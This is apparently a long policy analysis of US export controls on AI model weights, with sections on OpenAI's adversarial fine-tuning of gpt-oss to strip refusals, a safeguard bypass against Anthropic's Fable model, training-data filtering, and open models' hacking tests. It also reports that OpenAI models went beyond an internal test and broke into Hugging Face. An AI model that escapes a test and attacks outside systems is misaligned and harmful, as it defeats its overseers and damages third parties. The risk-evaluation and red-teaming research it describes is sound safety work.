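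6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10^26, and the extra training for R1 was small by comparison. 4E091 would not have covered a model like R1 even if an American company had built it and kept the weights private. R1's release also would not have freed any closed model above 10^26 from control, at least on a natural reading of the exemption, because DeepSeek had published methods for reaching that level of ability with much less compute.

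On 29 January Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. It would also have barred Americans from investing in Chinese AI development and from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions. Hawley argued that American money and data going into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States.

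The ban on imports could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The ban on exports also threatened American open-weight developers, because users in China can access a public download page. The bill had no clear exception for published material, so a developer might have had to block visitors from China, as the government once required of people who posted encryption software, or stop publishing altogether.

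The bill would have done little about R1. China would have kept the model and the skills that produced it, and people in other countries could still have downloaded it. The Americans most affected would have been those using or studying Chinese models, including researchers looking for security flaws in them. Cutting off American research and investment might have slowed some Chinese companies, but DeepSeek had trained its model in China with its own money and had learned partly from American work that was already public. Hawley's concern about dependence on Chinese technology was more reasonable, although a rule for sensitive government systems could have addressed it without criminalising downloads. The bill has not become law.

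### Rescission and repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Industry and allied governments had protested, mainly about the limits on chips. The administration dropped the model-weight control along with the rest of the rule, so the decision doesn't show that officials had rejected the idea of controlling closed weights.

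The White House was clearer about open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It said these models would help start-ups avoid depending on a single provider, let businesses and public bodies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and give academics models to study. It also saw geostrategic value in open models because they could become worldwide standards in business and research, and concluded that the United States needed leading ones of its own.

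To support open models, the plan proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain, and having NTIA help smaller businesses adopt them. NTIA had recognised most of these benefits a year earlier. The new administration gave more weight to competition with China and less to deciding in advance when a model would be too dangerous to publish. It still wanted government experts to test the most advanced models for national security risks.

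4E091 stayed in the regulations, as GAO found, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS confirmed there that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how the weight control would have worked in practice, or of whether anyone would have published a model to escape it.

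A few parts of the 2025 rule survived, all of them covering chips and computing hardware, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under new BIS controls, exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, even if the data centre is outside China. This makes it harder for Chinese developers to train models on rented chips, but it doesn't restrict what they do with the weights afterwards.

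Closed American weights no longer have their own export control classification number, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. BIS can still block particular transfers through the Entity List or an is-informed letter, such as the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026.

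## Testing gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse before release

When BIS exempted published weights in January 2025, it did not say how dangerous a model would have to be to lose the exemption, so developers had to judge for themselves whether a model was safe to publish. OpenAI had to make that decision in August 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, the larger with about 120 billion parameters. The concern was that a small group might use the model to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained dangerous versions of the larger model before publishing the safe one.

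### Why OpenAI trained its own model towards misuse

Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released model, which a determined attacker would alter first. The OpenAI team therefore altered gpt-oss as it expected such an attacker to. It trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, after which the model almost never refused and kept its general abilities. It then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private and described its methods only in outline.

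The study assumed a skilled team of attackers that could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Few terrorist groups fit that description. The study was meant to estimate the most that outsiders could get out of the model, which is the right question for a release that nobody can reverse.

OpenAI's internal safety rules class a model as "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In July 2025, the company began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High. Its closed o3 model, released that April, was below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared their malicious version of gpt-oss with o3, because a version that did no better than o3 was probably below High too. They didn't test whether gpt-oss could help improve AI systems, another danger the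 rules track, because it was far from High in that area and extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

### The biology tests

OpenAI trained the biology version on specialist material and taught it to search the web while working on a problem. Wallace and colleagues then gave it four sets of questions. One covered practical know-how that experts rarely write down, and another required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the other two, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one of these, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used and that were not online, so the model could not have memorised them. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

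The altered model beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and scored lower on the other three sets. It did better than human experts on the long written answers but worse at finding mistakes in published procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. The study's main finding that gpt-oss fell short of o3 is therefore accurate for OpenAI's own tests but slightly overstated for SecureBio's.

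Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three existing Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often by a small margin. It was clearly better only on the 52 unpublished procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had not given the Chinese models the same malicious training, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little danger.

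### The cyber tests

For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. It trained the model on 264 of the easier challenges and kept professional-level ones for the final test. It also used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a longer attack from beginning to end.

The extra training hardly helped. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably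 attract attention.

The model failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses that have little to do with hacking, so a developer that fixed them would probably make the model better at hacking without intending to.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, meaning the risk the release would add to what already existed. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so withholding it would have denied attackers little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability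 but would not significantly advance what was available. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

This was a much better basis for a decision than refusal rates, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision about its own product. No law required it to test. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a year later the US government had a voluntary safety review for advanced models, which apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy thinks that open models should face the same review as closed ones and that the government should restrict access to any that fail.

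Wallace and colleagues shared NTIA's concern about relying on marginal risk alone, and thought that even small open models might eventually reach High.

### What the tests could not show

Wallace and colleagues compared the model's answers to questions about laboratory work with those of experts, which doesn't measure how much the model helps someone do the work. To measure that, researchers would need to give comparable groups of novices the same practical work, some with the model and some with only the internet. The comparison with experts could overstate the danger if novices can't put good answers into practice, or understate it if the model helps with steps that the questions left out.

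Anecdotes about dangerous answers have the same weakness. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make a virus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The exchange shows that the model would comply, but not that its answer was correct or that a novice could have used it.

The cyber tests also did not closely resemble real attacks. The training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and even the simulated networks were simpler than a large company's.

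The tests also could not predict later improvements. Wallace and colleagues gave the model only basic tools and acknowledged that better tools or more training data might have raised its scores. A year later, in August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and advertised its "emergent cyber capabilities". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training after the initial, most expensive stage. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another organisation with enough skill and computing power might have made similar gains. Zhipu has far more of both than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but OpenAI's estimate was an upper limit only for the training methods and tools of 2025, and people can still apply newer ones to gpt-oss.

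### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had removed hazardous material and roughly halved the biology text in several datasets. It found no substantial effect from this when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut in the same way.

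In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data much more aggressively. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small AI model to keep harmless documents that the strictest filter would have discarded. The full filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

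The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on one test of biology with possible weapons uses, which did not let them compare the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models remained substantially resistant. Developers' usual safeguards tend to fail within a few hundred steps because they only suppress knowledge that a model already has, which further training can easily revive. A filtered model has to be taught the subject almost from the beginning.

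The result is promising for open weights because the protection is built into the weights themselves. But the attack was small, using about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars to rent. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend thousands of times as much, and these experiments don't show that filtering would withstand an attack on that scale.

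The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with another technique, circuit breaking, which disrupts the way a model processes harmful material. None of their defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text. They observed that a person who can find such text can also read it without a model's help. This is somewhat reassuring, though a novice might still need the model to explain the text.

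The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues tested their factual knowledge, not their ability to plan or carry out an attack. A much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

### What open models could do by late 2026

By mid-2026 the strongest open models were well ahead of gpt-oss. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released that June, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build a working attack on a software flaw when CAISI gave no malicious reason.

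Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July. The British and American institutes jointly tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

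The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In OpenAI's study a year earlier, no model completed even an easy simulated network without hints. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but the improvement is clear.

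The simulated network had a built-in route for the attack, no active defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. That danger is real, but much narrower than the ability to break into any network.

The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better against stronger defences. Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was about as capable on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* adds that these networks had basic protections such as real-time antivirus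 software. Kimi completed the full attack on one network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Neither completed the hardest network. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the tests cost about $42 per successful attack. The institute did not have to remove any safeguards first.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment on real software, the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who did the same could use the attacks until the next update.

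There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were right. On two general science tests, GLM-5.2 scored within five points of GPT-5.5, one of the strongest closed models of that spring. OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, five months before it released GPT-5.2. If the biological abilities of open models have kept pace with their general abilities, the best ones have probably passed the level at which OpenAI began taking extra precautions. This inference is a poor substitute for the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

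### How much time a publication ban could buy

These comparisons make it possible to estimate how long open models take to match closed ones:

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
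| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The July estimate of the gap in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was shorter than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. In December, the institute wrote that the gap had "broadly held".

The figures differ partly because they come from different tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Zhipu placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming tests, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

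The lag limits what the United States could gain by forbidding its own developers to publish weights while foreign developers remained free to do so. For a given level of ability:

delay from the ban = date a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model − date the American developer would have published

A ban on publishing a model's weights causes no delay in public access to its capabilities if an equally capable foreign model is already public. If Anthropic had wanted to publish the weights of Mythos 5 in June 2026 and a ban had stopped it, the delay would have been about five months, because Kimi K3.1 Pro offered comparable hacking ability to anyone with suitable hardware in November. For gpt-oss, the delay would have been very short, because existing open models nearly matched it on most of the biology tests. American developers rarely publish their best models, so most real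 cases would be closer to gpt-oss than to Mythos 5.

A ban could gain more time than the current lag if foreign developers depend on American weights to catch up, or if they fail to reproduce some future advance. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that they largely did, and quickly. The current lag would also no longer limit the time gained if China stopped its own developers from publishing.

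AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The same few months would help less against biological weapons, since developing and stockpiling treatments usually takes much longer.

### Open models in defence

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of the world's open models. The intruders were OpenAI models that had gone beyond an internal test, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first asked leading closed models to analyse the records of the attack. Because the records were full of real attack commands, the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

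Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, reconstruct the attack and identify the stolen credentials. Running the model locally also kept those credentials within the company's systems during the analysis.

The company has an interest in promoting open models, but it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed ones. Providers could solve much of the problem by giving trusted defenders fewer restrictions. SC Media reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that do this. It also quoted a security specialist who still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models blocked more legitimate work. ORF Middle East objects that the programmes cover only a few hundred organisations and that nobody can know who will be attacked next.

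Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about organisations with few security staff, which can't quickly use a new model to repair old systems. But Hugging Face was able to investigate a real attack with GLM-5.2, which got only about a third of the way through the simulated attack that the best closed models often completed. A restriction that applied only to the most capable models could still let defenders use models like it.

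## The June 2026 export directive against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS had never enforced 4E091, its 2025 control on closed weights, so this was the first time the US government had enforced an export control on an AI model. Both models were closed, but Commerce could send the same kind of letter to a developer that was about to publish open weights.

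### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The main purpose was to let officials assess the models' hacking abilities. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a classified threshold determines which models count. The government reportedly settled the details in August but kept them private, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

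*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes section 3(c), in which Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models. A contributor to Just Security pointed out that Trump could not have imposed such a scheme anyway without an existing or new statute. Commerce soon relied on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but only against Anthropic.

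### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two models share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

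Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

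The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A company can look up its engineers' citizenship and apply the deemed-export rule to them, but it can't easily do the same for the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to the model. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on citizenship and nationality.

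### The dispute over the bypass

Lutnick cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from adversaries' military intelligence services. He didn't mention the bypass, so Anthropic had to infer that it was probably the government's concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

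Anthropic defended itself by distinguishing a narrow bypass, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal bypass. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, and that no developer could block every bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

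The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited the single flaw. The directive therefore did nothing to reduce marginal risk from the capabilities in Amazon's report, since an attacker could get them from a free download.

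Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the tests covered only what Amazon had found. A technique that works on easy flaws might, with more effort, work on hard ones, where the underlying model was well ahead of its rivals. Officials could reasonably have worried about this over a weekend, but it is a weaker reason for a shutdown lasting two and a half weeks, unless they found further evidence.

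On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned the decision in a letter to Lutnick, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard. They also asked whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

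### The exemption of 26 June and the restoration

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. He kept the right to change the terms, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports, and the licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in force.

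The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could read the names on the Mythos list, while anyone could open a Fable account. Developers of open-weight models have no such list of users to give officials.

Fable returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

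Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work. But Anthropic made the promises just after Commerce had shut down its best products, and other developers must have seen the risk of declining a voluntary review. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

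### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence to export any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in military intelligence work in certain countries, including China and Russia.

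Under section 4817, officials are supposed to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process with public notice. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. His answer is easier to accept for section 744.22(b), which concerns a particular risk of diversion, than for section 4817, whose process would mean little if Commerce could avoid it by writing to companies one at a time.

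Section 744.22(b) concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that models this good at hacking could plausibly interest foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Commerce could answer that Chinese intelligence officers might use accounts opened in Canada or Brazil, but they might also use accounts opened by Americans, which the directive didn't cover.

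Both provisions also assume that export law covers AI models. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint for an engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never identified the item for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The weights might count as technology because people need them to run the model, but Anthropic's customers never receive them.

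### Why access had not counted as an export

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable a question, Anthropic's service receives it and returns an answer, but the model's weights stay where they are, so the Commerce Department had to treat access to the model as the export.

BIS had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software was not an export, provided the customer received no technology or source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on that advice, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in late June 2026. BIS also did not restrict remote use of models when it wrote 4E091.

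The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. This evidence is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. But the bill and three opinions that BIS never withdrew together make Commerce's position hard to defend.

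Commerce could argue that Fable's answers are the export. If Fable gave a foreign user controlled technical data about a missile, that answer might well count as one. But the Harvard Law Review essay on the case notes that a subscriber has only potential access to answers the model hasn't written, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. This theory could justify controlling particular answers, but not the whole service.

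Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic chose to negotiate, so Commerce never had to defend the controls against the company in court.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to cancel the directive and to restore its access while the case continued. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and that the directive went beyond the 2018 Act.

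The claim that Commerce exceeded its powers matters because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review. Legion would probably fail if it argued only that the decision was unwise or poorly explained.

No ruling in Legion's lawsuit had been reported by early December 2026. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm Legion wanted the court to stop. The government can now argue that the case is moot, and Legion's best reply is that Commerce could impose such controls again without warning. Unless a judge accepts that reply, courts probably won't decide whether remote access is an export until Commerce issues another directive.

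### Could a letter stop an open release?

Suppose an American developer plans to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, and BIS sends it an is-informed letter a week before the release. BIS would have a stronger legal case in one respect than it had with Anthropic, because sending unpublished weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export on any reading of the rules. The letter could therefore stop the developer from giving early copies to foreign partners.

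It is less clear that the letter could stop publication itself. BIS would argue that the file remains controlled until it is public, so the company needs a licence to upload it. The developer would rely on the exclusion for published material. The developer probably has the better argument, because the exclusion would be of little use to the people it is meant to protect if every first publication counted as an export of unpublished material.

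Few companies would challenge such a directive, however. Anthropic thought the directive was wrong and still complied the same evening. A developer facing criminal penalties would probably postpone the release and negotiate, so even a letter with a doubtful legal basis could allow several weeks for testing. If the tests found nothing alarming, the developer could publish, and the public would have lost only some time.

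Timing is the bigger problem. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic three days after it released the models. If Anthropic had published the weights instead, people all over the world would have had copies by then. BIS would need to know about a dangerous model before its release, and the voluntary review is the obvious way to find out. MacCarthy observes that this review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which would be a serious gap. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so BIS would have to write separately to any partner that already had the weights.

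### What changes once the weights are public

BIS cannot use section 744.22(b) against published weights, because they are outside the EAR. The approved list and the new classifier that settled the Anthropic dispute would not work for published weights either, because both depended on customers reaching the models through a service.

BIS would still have some power over what the developer kept private, such as its training code, an improved version of the model, or the next model. It could also act against an American who knowingly helped Chinese military intelligence adapt the published weights. These measures might slow a foreign army that needed expert help, but they would not stop a criminal who could use the downloaded model without it.

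### The rule BIS would need

BIS would have to amend § 734.7 to control published weights, so that publishing certain weights no longer took them outside the EAR. It once made a similar exception for encryption software. It would also need a licence requirement for those weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models above some technical threshold into ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified permanently. Unlike a private letter to one developer, that would give all developers the same published standard.

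BIS would then have to decide what a developer could lawfully post. A writer for Just Security notes that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users were, which would end the open access that defines such models. If the rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, blocking foreign downloads, as under the 1996 encryption rule, would not be enough. Developers would also have to check users' nationality, the same problem that led Anthropic to shut down its models.

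A carelessly written amendment could also cover foreign models. The EAR apply to items in the United States whatever their origin, so an American website might need a licence to send a Chinese model's weights to a user in France. That user could get the same file from a Chinese site. BIS could avoid this by limiting the rule to unpublished weights. Any licensing system would also face a free speech challenge, and Vagle thinks it should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech.

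Requiring notice to BIS would be easier to justify than requiring a licence. Notice at the time of publication, as for non-standard encryption code, would be useless for model weights. But 30 days' notice for the most capable models would give officials time to test them and, if necessary, send a letter. BIS would still need a clear legal basis for stopping the few models that failed.

### Where export controls can still act

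In September 2026, Khawam used the Anthropic case to introduce the problem of open-weight models. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce these models' risks after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning places where something must pass through a person or company the government can regulate.

For an American model, the best chokepoint is the developer before release, when only one or a few copies exist. After release there is no comparable chokepoint, even at the American websites that host models, because users can copy the weights to other sites or pass them directly to each other. Computing hardware is a more durable chokepoint, because companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train the next model or serve one to millions of customers. Restricting hardware is much less useful against a small group running one model on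 a few rented machines.

A foreign developer that publishes its own weights doesn't pass through the first of these chokepoints, so a letter from Commerce can't stop the release, though chip controls might delay the model's training. This limits what Commerce can achieve even with a lawful directive, and the Anthropic case may have made foreign open models more attractive. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

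Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the directive. Only the advertising could have been a response, since nobody trains such a model overnight. But the advertising was right about a real weakness of closed American models. A foreign hospital or bank could now lose access to them in an evening because of a dispute it had no part in, while any weights it had downloaded would keep working.

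In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran US export controls when the government relaxed its encryption rules, describes a familiar pattern in which strict American controls on products such as encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He also thinks that uncontrolled access to advanced AI is dangerous and that no technical safeguard will hold forever, and he finds no clearly better policy than staying ahead.

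## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over Chinese open models

By July 2026, a month after the directive limiting what foreigners could get from an American AI company, officials in Washington were discussing whether to restrict Americans' access to Chinese companies' models. The US rules of 2023 and 2025 had treated American weights as the ones worth protecting, but the strongest open-weight models were now Chinese, and American companies were building products on them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had argued in June that the spread of these models would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage and its intelligence services more ways to attack, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

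### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever released, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Moonshot's website, as quoted by CyberScoop. In British and American government tests, its hacking ability was well below that of the best closed models.

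Moonshot did not upload the full weights until 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. For the eleven days before that, the company still controlled the model, and a rule against publication could have worked. But Moonshot was in Beijing, so only the Chinese government could have stopped the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, said he was surprised that it had not.

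### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

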